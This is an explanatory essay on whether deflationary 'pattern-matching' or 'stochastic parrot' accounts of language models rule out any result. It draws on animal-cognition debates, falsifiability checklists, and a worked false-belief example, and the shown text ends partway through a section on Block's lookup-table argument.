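# When "It's Only Pattern Matching" Can Explain Any Result: Testing Deflationary Accounts of Language Models

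## What the pattern-matching explanation says and how it stretches

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. These programs can answer exam questions, write software and solve puzzles, but researchers disagree about how they do it. A deflationary explanation credits a model with less than its behaviour suggests. The most common is that a model that seems to reason is only matching patterns, and gets the right answer because the question resembles earlier examples.

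Pattern-matching explanations have often turned out to be correct, but they are hard to disprove. Outsiders can seldom check which examples a model learned from, and similarity comes in degrees, so a defender can nearly always suppose that the training data contained something similar enough.

### How developers train a model

Developers start with a training corpus, which is all the text and other data from which the model will learn. They cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training procedure looks up the token that did follow and computes a penalty:

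penalty = −log p(actual next token | tokens before it)

If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69; if it gave 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average penalty over the corpus. The trained model approximates how probable each continuation is in a given context, and it yields probabilities even for sentences that nobody has written before. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that it is not a table of stored completions.

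After this stage, called pretraining, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs, developers turn those preferences into a reward signal, and training shifts the parameters towards outputs that earn more reward. Developers also reward answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a sum. Lin points out that training on instructions and feedback changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge, so it isn't a detachable filter.

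Developers freeze the model's parameters when training ends, but the finished product may still give the model new material, such as web search results. An answer can come from a page the search just found, and anyone explaining the answer needs to know whether it did.

It is hard to see most of what is in a training corpus, partly because of its size. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, listed 570 gigabytes of training data for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. That is something like a million books of plain text. They warned of "documentation debt", which developers face when a dataset has no documentation and has grown too large for anyone to document afterwards. The companies behind the best-known models also generally do not publish their corpora. Even a copy of the public web might not include everything a model was trained on. Emily Bender,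 a linguist at the University of Washington and one of the paper's two lead authors, told El Español, in *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), that companies have hired people to write dialogues and possible answers, which need not appear on any public page.

### The stochastic parrot

The paper by Bender and colleagues is also the best-known source of the deflationary explanation. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities and without reference to meaning. They call such a system a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance).

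Bender and colleagues argued that a language pairs forms, the marks and sounds, with meanings, but that a language model's training data contain only forms. They concluded that a system that learns to predict strings of forms has no access to meaning, however fluent it becomes. In their view, readers supply the coherence they find in its output, because they read any text by building a partial picture of whoever wrote it and what the writer took for granted. They denied outright that a language model's text rests on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind.

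Much of what people now call the stochastic parrot argument is missing from the paper. Most of it is about the energy and money that large models consume, the biases in their data, and the harm that fluent text can do when it has no accountable author. According to Lin, people detached the phrase from this broader critique and reused it as a general theory of language models. Singal, in *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid*, quotes the researcher David Manheim complaining that people keep repeating the phrase without specifying what the argument is.

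In an interview published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender explained that a model parrots things back, "but not verbatim", which is what the word "stochastic" conveys. Bender and colleagues reported that BERT, a Google model, had the best results of its day on several tests of understanding, but they objected to how it got them. Language models, they wrote, succeed only in tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form. This claim comes with no procedure for telling in advance which tasks those are, so when a model passes a new test, a reader can always add the test to the list afterwards.

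Bender later made two statements that, taken literally, describe random guessing rather than pattern matching. In the interview with Costello and colleagues, she said that when a model's output is true or useful, that is "by chance". *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, in The Student Life, reports a lecture in which she compared asking a model with asking a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. Random guessing is easy to refute as an explanation. If a question has two possible answers, a guesser gets ten independent versions right about once in a thousand attempts (1/2¹⁰ = 1/1024). The more charitable reading is that the process selects text for being likely, never for being true, and that likely text is often true. On that reading, her claim is compatible with a model that is right every time.

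*We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) makes the other statement, that even flawless performance of a task people associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. That may be so, but it is a claim about what should be called intelligent. It doesn't explain why the model got the answers right, which a deflationary explanation has to do.

The argument's age also matters. Bender recalled in the same interview that in late 2020 people mainly used language models as components of larger systems, for example to choose between candidate transcriptions of speech, and that she and her co-authors felt on "thin ice" with the passage behind the phrase. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the magazine The Argument objected that the term described models trained only to predict the next token, at a time when further training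 for specific tasks was in its infancy. Today's models have also learned from human judgements of their answers. The people who rate answers understand them and reward the correct and helpful ones, so meaning has some influence on the training signal, even if, as a defender can reply, the model receives each rating only as a number attached to a string. The 2021 argument was about systems that learn from string prediction, and extending it to later models requires a further argument.

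### Two appeals that absorb a success

An invented example shows how the explanation works in practice. Psychologists use false-belief stories to find out whether a child can keep what is true apart from what somebody believes. Here is one:

> Marta puts her violin in the cupboard and goes for a walk. While she is out, her brother moves it to the attic. Marta comes home and wants to play. Where will she look first?

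The right answer is the cupboard, because Marta does not know about the move. If a model gives this answer, one explanation is that it kept track of what Marta had seen. A defender of pattern matching can argue instead that the training data contained a similar story. This is plausible, since the test is famous and textbooks and websites describe it at length.

An experimenter then rewrites the story, replacing Marta with a baker called Tomas, the violin with a jar of yeast, the cupboard with a shelf and the attic with a cold room. The model answers correctly again. The defender of the pattern-matching explanation replies that only the nouns have changed, and that the corpus must contain many stories with this plot.

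This reply appeals to the training data. It rests on a principle Bender gave TIME, that nobody can expect a machine-learning system to learn what is not in its training data. But "in" can mean three things here. The corpus might contain this very story, other stories with the same plot, or the many sentences from which a learner could work out that people act on what they have seen. In the third sense, the appeal is true of nearly everything a model can do. It then no longer competes with the richer explanation, because a model that tracked beliefs would also have got that ability from its training data.

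A defender can also appeal to a surface cue, a feature of the input that correlates with the right answer but doesn't make it right. In both stories, the right answer is the first place mentioned. A ten-line program that always picks the first place mentioned would get a thousand stories of this pattern right, but nobody would say it understands belief.

The experimenter responds by opening the story with a sentence about the attic, and the model still answers "the cupboard". The defender then suggests that the cue may have been the verb "puts", which appears right next to the correct answer. The experimenter keeps the verb where it was but lets Marta watch through a window as her brother carries the violin upstairs. Marta now knows about the move, so the right answer is the attic, and the model gives it. The defender replies that psychologists also use control stories like this one, and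 that those will have been in the training data.

The defender can attribute the model's success on each version of the test to pattern matching. If the wording is new, a cue may have survived the change, and if the experimenter removes the cue, the training corpus may have contained that version too. If the model had got the window story wrong, the defender would have taken the error as confirmation, because pattern matching should fail on text that doesn't resemble the training data. Critics call the explanation unfalsifiable because it can be made to fit every outcome.

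Still, both appeals have often been right. Bender and colleagues cited experiments in which researchers removed spurious cues from test items and so exposed systems that had relied on them. They also cited work that used prompts alone to extract personal information from a language model's training data, with larger models more susceptible than smaller ones. Lin, who rejects the idea that a model is a giant lookup table, grants that models do reproduce snippets of their corpus, especially boilerplate and famous passages. This is memorisation, which means storing particular training examples so that the model can reproduce them. If the corpus contains test items or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination, a high score may reflect only memorisation. It is therefore sensible to start out suspicious of a model's success on a false-belief story in its textbook wording.

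The defender needs evidence for the suspicion. Finding Marta's story in the corpus would establish a fact about the model's training, while reversing the order of the places and seeing the score fall sharply would establish a fact about how the model gets its answers. A defender who has done neither has added an auxiliary assumption, an extra supposition that the hypothesis needs to fit the result. The exchange above already contains four: that the corpus held the original story, that it held others with the same plot, that a verb revealed the place, and that the corpus also held the version with the window.

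### Morgan's canon and two kinds of simplicity

Defenders of deflationary explanations often treat them as the default, usually because they are simpler. Researchers in animal behaviour have argued over the same point since the 1890s. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule now known as Morgan's canon, which says that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if one lower on the psychological scale can account for it. In 1903 he revised the rule to apply where the lower processes can "fairly" account for the behaviour.

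Psychologists soon took the canon for a rule of parsimony, which says to choose the simplest explanation available. Thomas (2019), in *Morgan's Canon*, traces this misreading back to 1896. He found that 18 of 32 history-of-psychology textbooks published between 1991 and 2005 presented the canon as a rule of parsimony, and only three gave a generally accurate account of it. Morgan had rejected this reading on the page after he stated the canon. He imagined a critic objecting that the rule may blind us to the simplest explanation, and replied that "surely the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of truth". That reply would make little sense if he had thought the lower explanation was always the simpler one.

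An explanation that posits less mind can take longer to state, as in the case of a dog that opens a garden gate. "The dog understands latches" is short but posits a lot of mind. The lower explanation posits very little, but it needs a history: the dog pushed its head through the bars many times, once it happened to lift the latch, the escape rewarded the movement, and over some weeks the useless movements dropped out. Each part of that history may be true.

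If simplicity does not support Morgan's canon, the canon needs another justification. Philosophers have generally considered Morgan's own argument fatally flawed. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) disagree in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, although their main aim is to place the argument within Morgan's larger framework, not to defend it or the canon. They find that the argument assumes that an organism with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new adaptive advantage. Both assumptions are about organisms that evolved, so anyone who applies the canon to language models needs a separate argument about what training produces.

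Morgan's remark also brings out an ambiguity in the word "simple". An explanation can have a simple mechanism, meaning it places little machinery inside the system, or it can be a simple theory, meaning little has to be stated, auxiliary assumptions included, before it yields the results. Pattern matching usually has the simpler mechanism, since it needs no component in the model that represents what Marta knows. Whether it is also the simpler theory depends on the test results. If the model answers only the textbook story correctly, one supposition about the corpus is enough, and the deflationary explanation is simple in both senses. If the model also answers the versions with the baker, the attic and the window, a defender of pattern matching has to state several suppositions, while the rival explanation can still cover every version by saying that the model tracks who saw what. Some philosophers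 would also ask whether an explanation open to endless additions is infinitely complex.

The same standard has to apply to the belief-tracking explanation, though. Suppose that the model handles all of Marta's stories but fails when the cupboard is made of glass, so that she can see from the doorway that the violin has gone. A defender of belief-tracking will want to say that the model knows how seeing works and merely overlooked the glass. That is also an auxiliary assumption, and until somebody checks it, it counts against the theory as much as an unchecked claim about the corpus does against pattern matching.

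## How to tell whether the explanation rules anything out

An explanation that fits every possible result gives no reason to expect one result over another. A researcher can check a pattern-matching explanation for this fault by writing it down in a sentence and listing the results that could not happen if the sentence were true. Before anyone runs the test, the researcher shows the list to someone who believes the explanation. If that person rejects an item because they had a different version in mind, they can write down that version and what it rules out. If they can't name any result it rules out, there is no point in running the test.

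The list has to come first because people are good at accommodation, which means fitting an explanation to a result they have already seen.

*The Mimicry Trap* (Gilestro, 2026) describes a bumblebee experiment that shows how a deflationary explanation can be tested. Loukola and colleagues (2017) let bees watch a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. If the watching bees learned only to copy the movement they saw, they should have moved the same ball. When the demonstrator was gone, they rolled the closest ball, although they had seen the demonstrator move one further away, so they were not simply copying. They may still have learned something modest, for example that any ball near the target brings sugar, but that is a different explanation and needs its own list of results that it rules out.

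### Writing the explanation down

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) set aside the phrase "stochastic parrot" and wrote down a claim that people often take it to imply, which is that regularities such as which tokens occur together, and surface-level syntax, can explain everything a model does. They had to restrict the claim to superficial patterns because, they note, if a pattern can have any level of abstraction, essentially everything in their paper is pattern matching.

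If the restricted claim is right, a model won't follow an instruction when familiar word sequences favor a different output. To test this, Zimmerman and colleagues invented rules for fictional languages, combining features that are rare or unknown in real ones. They described each rule in ordinary English, gave no examples of correct output, and collected 50 outputs per rule from each of four models, one of which they ran with and without step-by-step reasoning. For every rule, at least one model showed clear signs of following it, and for most rules most models did.

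These are early results from a preprint and cover only some of the planned rules. A defender of the claim can also object to the wording, since Zimmerman and colleagues say there is no sharp boundary between superficial and abstract patterns. The models may have used patterns slightly more abstract than those the claim mentions. But anyone who argues this has to say which patterns those are and what a model limited to them could not do.

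Surprisal theory, an account of reading difficulty, has a similar flexibility, one that can be proved. According to the theory, a word is harder to process the less predictable it is, as measured by its surprisal, −log p(word | preceding words). But the theory does not specify which language model should supply the probability. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) proves that, for any pattern of processing difficulty, one can construct a language model whose surprisal reproduces it. If readers slow down at the word "the", for example, a model that gives "the" a low probability would account for it.

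In practice, researchers had assumed that the right probabilities were those of the process that generated the training corpus. That assumption made the theory testable, because it implied that models that fit the corpus better should also predict reading times better. The paper cites a 2023 study by Oh and Schuler, which found that this holds only up to a certain model size, after which the predictions get worse. The pattern-matching explanation can fit any score if its defenders are free to suppose whatever they like about the contents of the corpus. To prevent this, someone has to search the corpus or, before the test, state an assumption about what it contains.

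### Seven questions for a sceptic

Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, has put together a more general checklist. He uses the term "mimicry trap" for a way of arguing that starts from a commitment to the view that a certain kind of thing cannot be intelligent. When that thing does something that would count as evidence of intelligence elsewhere, the person arguing reclassifies the evidence as imitation to keep their view.

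One of Gilestro's examples is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry. In 1772 eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her and signed a statement that the poems were hers. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley; but it could not produce a poet". No poem could have changed his mind, because he had decided beforehand that an African woman could not be a poet. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the arguments in the two cases.

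His seven tests fall into two tiers, structural and symptomatic. He considers failing any one structural test enough for a diagnosis. The symptomatic tests count only when a critic makes the same objection whatever the details of the case.

| Tier | Test | Question for the critic | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Falsifiability | What evidence would change your mind? | No result would, or the critic drops each criterion once a system meets it |
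| Structural | Invisible absence | Are you saying that something unobservable is missing? | The outputs match an intelligent agent's, but the critic denies the "essence" |
| Structural | Ontological precedence | Does your conclusion follow from what the thing is? | The conclusion stands whatever the evidence |
| Symptomatic | Consistency | Would you apply this standard to humans? | Machines face a different standard |
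| Symptomatic | Goal-post | Have your criteria changed since a system met them? | The critic dismisses a benchmark that used to matter |
| Symptomatic | Mechanism | Do you object to how the system works, or to what it does? | The critic dismisses good performance because of the process behind it |
| Symptomatic | Contamination | Does having learned count against the system? | Training disqualifies a model, but education does not disqualify a person |

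Gilestro also asks sceptics to imagine that models keep improving until they match human experts on unfamiliar problems, and to say at what point they would concede that this is no longer mimicry. An acceptable answer must be operational, meaning that somebody could run the test and measure the outcome. It must also be consistent, so that a human or an animal who met it would get the same credit. Finally, the sceptic must fix it in advance and promise to accept the result. "The model must genuinely understand belief" is not operational because it doesn't specify a test. Requiring the model to solve a thousand false-belief stories without a mistake would be operational, but few people could do it.

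Under the consistency condition, the same score on a false-belief test can still be weaker evidence in a language model's case than in a four-year-old's, without any double standard. The child has probably never read about the test, while the model may have been trained on hundreds of descriptions of it. A fairer comparison would be with a psychologist who knows the literature on these tests. We would want to test the psychologist on unfamiliar stories too.

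A single failed structural test also probably doesn't settle anything. Someone who can't name evidence against their view may just be bad at thinking up experiments. The view may still rule out many results that a more imaginative colleague could list.

The test for an invisible absence can also catch innocent people. A student who has stolen the answer sheet hands in the same paper as one who knows the subject. A teacher who says that the first student lacks knowledge is denying something she can't see in the paper, and she is right. The difference will show when she changes the questions. Gilestro allows for this later, when he explains that he objects only to a missing property that makes no difference to any evidence. Call the property E, the behaviour B and the evidence about the mechanism M. By Bayes' rule:

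odds on E after the evidence = odds on E before × P(B, M | E) / P(B, M | not E)

If E makes no difference to B or M, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. The student's knowledge does make a difference, so it passes. This test is a better criterion than the warning sign in the table.

As for ontological precedence, some sound conclusions do follow from what a thing is. If developers freeze a model's parameters in March and give it no access to search, it cannot know who won the elections held that November. If it named fifty winners correctly, we would conclude that our description of the model was wrong. Evidence can therefore count against an argument from a thing's nature, as long as it can count against the description of that nature.

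Gilestro applies the tests to nine positions, and all nine fail on falsifiability. He chose them as examples of the trap, so this doesn't show that a sound sceptical argument would pass, although he separately discusses seven stronger sceptical arguments and treats several as legitimate. At least one of the nine verdicts looks too harsh. Loru and colleagues (2025) found that six language models agreed with expert ratings of news sources 85 to 97% of the time, while human non-experts did no better than chance. They attributed the models' ratings to word associations and statistical priors, and Gilestro marks this position as unfalsifiable. But an explanation based on word associations rules out ratings that stay the same when an experimenter changes the vocabulary but not the source's credibility.

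### Floridi's thesis and the use of definitions

Gilestro's main target is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes AI as "agency without intelligence". Gilestro reconstructs the argument from Floridi's writings of 2023:

1. Intelligence requires the processing of meanings.
2. Language models process the formal structure of texts and not their meaning.
3. Therefore language models have no intelligence, however sophisticated their behaviour.

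Gilestro says Floridi's argument functions as a tautology, because nobody who accepts its premises can let a model's behaviour count against its conclusion. But anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument has to accept its conclusion. If every clock in a shop runs slow, and this clock is from the shop, then this clock runs slow. If we time the clock and it keeps good time, one of the premises is false. So the question is whether any evidence could count against Floridi's second premise. Gilestro finds no such evidence specified in Floridi's work, and says he would withdraw the charge if somebody supplied a criterion for what would count.

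The first premise is a proposal about what "intelligence" should mean, so it doesn't have to be empirical. People can still argue about whether it draws a useful distinction and whether it treats humans and machines alike. Gilestro also relies on a definition. He defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, especially new ones, through flexible and appropriate behaviour, which makes it much easier for a machine to qualify. Neither definition helps anyone predict whether a model will solve the false-belief story in which Marta watches her violin being moved. Floridi's conclusion is therefore a claim about what to call intelligent, as is Bender and Inie's remark about flawless performance.

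*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) makes claims that are easier to test by experiment. They concern abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a likely explanation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. Floridi and colleagues argue that language models only appear to reason this way, because they have learned the statistics of the many explanations people have written and produce more text of the same kind.

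Floridi and colleagues suggest that a language model is like a student who has seen many worked solutions. If a puzzle has a new twist, people can adapt, while the model "may fail". But "may fail" also allows the model to succeed. When models outperform people, Floridi and colleagues reply that the models could have been trained on many similar examples. They say GPT-4's excellent results on a well-known test of visual analogies may come from descriptions of such problems in its training data, underlying patterns in that data, or fine-tuning. They attribute newer models' better explanations to a closer statistical approximation of language. They also say that if a future model of this kind included an "abduction engine", that would "only reinforce" their point, because it would show that the model had needed one.

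They do limit the thesis to models that work by completing tokens, and they say they are agnostic about other future systems. But within that limit, a model's failure supports the thesis and its success does not count against it. They could fix this by replacing "may fail" with a numerical prediction, such as that changing the format of a set of puzzles will lower a model's score by at least thirty percentage points and a human's by less than ten. A model whose score fell by only five points would then count against the thesis.

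### What the training objective predicts

Some people say, without going into detail, that a model has only learned to predict the next token. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call arguments of this type etiological because they appeal to a model's causal history. They argue that a model's training history makes a richer explanation unnecessary only if the two explanations compete and the training explanation is better. Two of the four authors work at Google, and all four defend a cautious willingness to attribute beliefs and desires to language models.

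Training a model to predict the next word often doesn't rule out that it learns to reason. Predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and finishing a syllogism about Socrates is a logic task. A model might get them right by recalling similar strings or by learning to add and draw inferences, and either would lower the penalty in training.

The same goes for false beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues consider the Sally-Anne task, a standard test with the same plot as the story about Marta's violin. They argue that the prediction of success on the standard wording and failure after small changes comes from the hypothesis that the model solves the task by superficial matching, not from next-token training itself. Next-token training is also compatible with the model having a general ability to work out what people believe, so it predicts neither success nor failure on the changed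 stories.

A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model which matches superficially would pass a changed story 20% of the time, and a model which tracks beliefs would pass 90% of the time. Then:

P(pass) = P(matching) × 0.2 + P(tracking) × 0.9

Someone who is sure of matching expects a pass rate of 20%, someone who is sure of tracking expects 90%, and someone who thinks the two are equally likely expects 55%. All three agree about how developers trained the model.

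A defender can reply that a model's history does lead to predictions once we add facts about the corpus, and sometimes it does. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, his son needs an operation, and the surgeon says, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that models gave this answer even when the story was changed so that the mother died in the crash or the surgeon was explicitly male. Anyone who knew how common the riddle is could have predicted that mistake, but not from the fact of next-token training alone.

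Even this mistake does not rule out a capacity to reason. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although Noah built it. Grzankowski and colleagues think the models may err in a similar way, giving a familiar answer too quickly. They also accept that an explanation based on training history can sometimes compete with a richer one. For example, if a model says it has conscious experiences, the many reports of such experiences in its training data plausibly explain why.

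### The same dispute about animals

Psychologists who study animals have had this difficulty with association, the learning of links between events, as when a dog salivates at a sound that has often come before food. *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and ‘Mere Association’* (Buckner, 2011) describes how association became the field's default hypothesis. Researchers do not accept that an animal reasoned until they have carefully ruled out mere association.

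Buckner defends this default on the grounds that associative learning is so widespread that it is always a possibility, not on the grounds that it is simple. Researchers have studied basic forms of it in sea slugs and fruit flies, and have even reported it in rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain. Memorisation is similarly always a possibility in language models.

He also adopts the philosopher Elliott Sober's definition of a higher mechanism as one that makes possible everything a lower mechanism does, and more. Experimenters can then put an animal in a situation where only the higher mechanism would produce a certain behaviour. If the behaviour doesn't appear, that is evidence against the higher mechanism. But the experimenters have to know what the lower mechanism cannot do, and this has been hard to establish for association.

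Beckers, De Houwer and Dwyer (2016) write in *Reasoning Versus Association in Animal Cognition* that "associative" is often shorthand for a whole class of models. Each model may be clear enough by itself, but together they can give outsiders the impression that associative theory explains almost any behaviour, especially after the fact. They endorse the psychologist Daniel Hanus's demand that researchers prefer an associative explanation only if it clearly and precisely predicts what an experiment will find.

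They also caution that a successful prediction does not prove a theory. A farmer whose knee aches before rain may predict the rain on a given day better than a meteorologist who can only explain it afterwards. They add that theories on which animals reason are also open to the complaint that they explain everything in retrospect. They recommend starting without a preference for either kind of theory and looking for decisive experiments, and they cite Cecilia Heyes (2012) in noting that this view is not new.

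Researchers on both sides had long believed that their experiments were decisive, so Beckers and colleagues also recommend adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design an experiment together and write down what each theory predicts before they run it. Beckers and colleagues warn that this is difficult and won't settle every dispute. In their example, Dwyer and Waldmann proposed to compare only one aspect of one theory of causal reasoning with specified associative alternatives, and did not claim that the outcome would decide between reasoning and association in general.

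An associative theory can be both precise and broad. In *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016) proposed a specific model that they say can learn optimal behaviour in a wide variety of natural circumstances. Its breadth alone is no reason for suspicion. A researcher with a record of an animal's experience can run the model and check whether it behaves as the animal did, but without that record, a defender of the model has to guess what the animal experienced.

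The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this point against the behaviourist B. F. Skinner in his essay "Skinner Skinned". His example is a person who hands over their money in their first hold-up. To explain this by past rewards and punishments, a behaviourist has to assume that earlier episodes in the victim's life trained the response. Nobody has observed these episodes, and the only reason to believe in them is that the explanation fails without them.

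### When "parrot" is only a description

A critic might answer that "stochastic parrot" was never meant as a hypothesis. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) treats the phrase as a metaphor that still captures how models can speak without being bound by the truth but no longer suits models built to reason in steps. People can debate whether a metaphor is helpful without needing an experiment that could refute it.

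If no success can count as evidence against the claim that a model is only pattern matching, then no failure can count as evidence for it. A critic who cites a model's wrong answer to a puzzle as proof of the claim is treating it as a hypothesis, and has to say which right answers would prove the opposite.

The deflationary claim is sometimes meant literally. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) quotes Bender and Hanna (2025) as writing that the models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". If "only" describes what happens inside a model, the claim needs a list of the results it rules out. If the claim follows from what Bender and Hanna mean by "understanding", it is a conceptual claim like Floridi's first premise, and a model's test scores aren't evidence for or against it.

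### Excusing every failure

People who credit models with real abilities can make their own view just as hard to refute, usually by distinguishing competence from performance. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who knows the material but panics in the exam is competent but performs poorly.

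They give three kinds of reason why a model might fail at something it can do. One is that the task may include an irrelevant demand. Hu and Frank, for example, tested whether models are sensitive to grammar by asking them which of two sentences is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". This added the demand of making an explicit judgement. The models often did better when Hu and Frank compared the probabilities the models gave to each sentence.

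A model may also have too little computation to reach the right answer. In one experiment, a model had to complete a sentence about someone who was making mini lamps from glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few internal steps but switched to the right answer, "glow sticks", after more. Finally, one process inside the model can interfere with another. Researchers trained a network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and found that it had formed a general method while answers it had memorised earlier were still making its results worse.

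The excuses had evidence behind them, since researchers in the first two cases changed the conditions and saw the results change, and in the third they examined the network itself. A dispute about letter puzzles shows what happens before such evidence is available. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person on puzzles in which one string of letters changes and the solver must change another in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw the models' scores fall, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which the models do badly without a tool such as a program that runs code.

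If counting is the problem, as Webb and colleagues reply, a model with a counting tool should recover most of its lost score. If it doesn't, they need another explanation, and each added explanation weakens their claim about analogies. Grzankowski and colleagues attribute the well-known failure to count the letter "r" in "strawberry" to the way models receive the word, as a few tokens rather than as separate letters. A user can test this by typing the word with spaces between the letters, which should make the model's count more accurate.

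The risky part of Millière and Rathkopf's definition is "under ideal conditions". Somebody who decides after each failure that the conditions were not ideal can credit a model with any competence. So a defender of belief-tracking should also state before the test which conditions count as fair and what score under them would be too low. Millière and Rathkopf say that the most direct way to check such an excuse is to look inside the model, though they warn that a feature or circuit found there may contribute little to what the model does.

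### Three versions for Marta's story

Here is one pattern-matching explanation of why a model says that Marta will look in the cupboard, and not in the attic where her brother put the violin:

> The model chooses whichever place the story mentions first.

This explanation rules out a correct answer whenever the right place comes second. If an experimenter writes twenty stories that open with a sentence about the attic, and the right answer is always the cupboard, the model should get all twenty wrong. Even ten correct answers would refute the explanation, although random guessing between the two places would also get about ten right. The experimenter can run this test without knowing what was in the training corpus.

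A second version is about stored examples:

> The model answers correctly if its training data contains a story with the same events in the same order, even if the names and objects differ, and otherwise it guesses.

This allows the version with Tomas the baker and his jar of yeast, but it forbids high scores on stories with a new sequence of events, such as one where Marta's brother leaves her a note saying where the violin is and the dog eats the note before she gets home. With twenty such stories and two possible answers each, a guesser gets fifteen or more right only about 2% of the time, so a defender could agree beforehand that fifteen would be too many. The defender would also have to agree on what counts as the same events, and someone would have to establish that the corpus contains no such story. If nobody can search the corpus, a forbidden result might occur and nobody could recognise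 it.

A defender may combine the two explanations and say that in some stories the model uses the first place mentioned, and in others it uses a stored example. That is reasonable, but the combined explanation rules out fewer results. Only success on stories where both methods fail would count against it, such as stories that are about eaten notes and mention the attic first.

The third version is the one people often fall back on:

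> The model answers by using regularities that it learned from its training data.

No score on any set of stories would contradict this, and somebody who believes in belief-tracking can accept it as it stands.

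## Whether unlimited flexibility makes a simple mechanism a complex theory

The pattern-matching account assumes only a simple mechanism inside the model, but if its defenders have to add an assumption after every test, the whole theory may end up longer than the richer one they rejected.

Voudouris, in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, notes that when psychologists discuss simple hypotheses about animals, they mean hypotheses about simple processes. This makes it easy to overlook the length of the theory itself. He lists nine definitions of a simple process, some of which contradict each other. On one of them, the simpler process is the one that needs less experience to produce the behaviour, and some psychologists have concluded that working out what others believe is simpler than association. By that standard, a language model that tracks beliefs is simpler than one that needs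 thousands of similar stories.

### How the explanation grows

The argument that pattern matching becomes a complex theory goes like this:

1. The mechanism alone, "the model answers by resemblance to earlier examples", does not say which questions the model will get right.
2. To explain a result, a defender therefore adds an assumption about the corpus or about a surface cue.
3. The assumption does not follow from the mechanism or from the assumptions the defender has already made.
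4. So every new result makes the theory one assumption longer.
5. After many results, the theory consists of the mechanism and a list with one entry for each result.

By then the explanation comes entirely from the list. Someone who had recorded only that the model passed the violin, yeast and window stories could predict its result on the next story just as well.

Suppose the pattern-matching mechanism takes m sentences to state and each result requires one new assumption, stated in one sentence. After n results, the theory is m + n sentences long. If m is 1 and a full description of belief-tracking takes ten sentences, pattern matching is the shorter theory for the first eight results, ties at the ninth and is longer from the tenth onwards. These numbers are invented, but with any numbers pattern matching would eventually be the longer theory, as long as the belief-tracking theory does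 not grow too.

A theory like this has no maximum length, which is enough to undermine the idea that pattern matching is simple by default. Some people would make the stronger claim that the theory is infinitely complex, but m + n is finite for every n, and researchers have run only a finite number of tests.

The third step is the easiest to attack, because a defender can often cover many results with one assumption, such as "the corpus contains every false-belief story that psychologists have published". That accounts for both the textbook story and the control story with the window, and the theory needs no further assumptions until an experimenter writes a story unlike any of the published ones.

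It is also not obvious that length should count against a theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* separates two readings of Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not multiply entities beyond necessity. On the modest reading, we should drop anything that explains nothing. Few people object to that, but it doesn't affect the defender, whose assumptions each explain a result. The argument depends on the stronger reading, on which we should prefer the theory with fewer assumptions even if every assumption in the longer one explains something. This is harder to justify, and Francis Crick thought it a dangerous tool in biology.

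One justification is that every extra assumption is another chance to be wrong. If two assumptions are independent, the probability that both are true is the product of their probabilities. Ten independent assumptions with a probability of 0.9 each have about a 35% chance of all being true. If each has a probability of 0.5, the chance is about one in a thousand. But assumptions about a corpus are rarely independent. A corpus that contains the original violin story probably contains retellings of it, so a defender who assumes both is only slightly more likely to be wrong than one who assumes only the first.

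### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of a trivial mechanism with a huge supplement. He was arguing against the idea that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed time, such as an hour, and tries to tell which is which. Block imagined a machine that stores every possible hour-long conversation in which the machine's side sounds like a sensible person. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that remark, picks one and types its next line. After the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and it continues this way for the hour.

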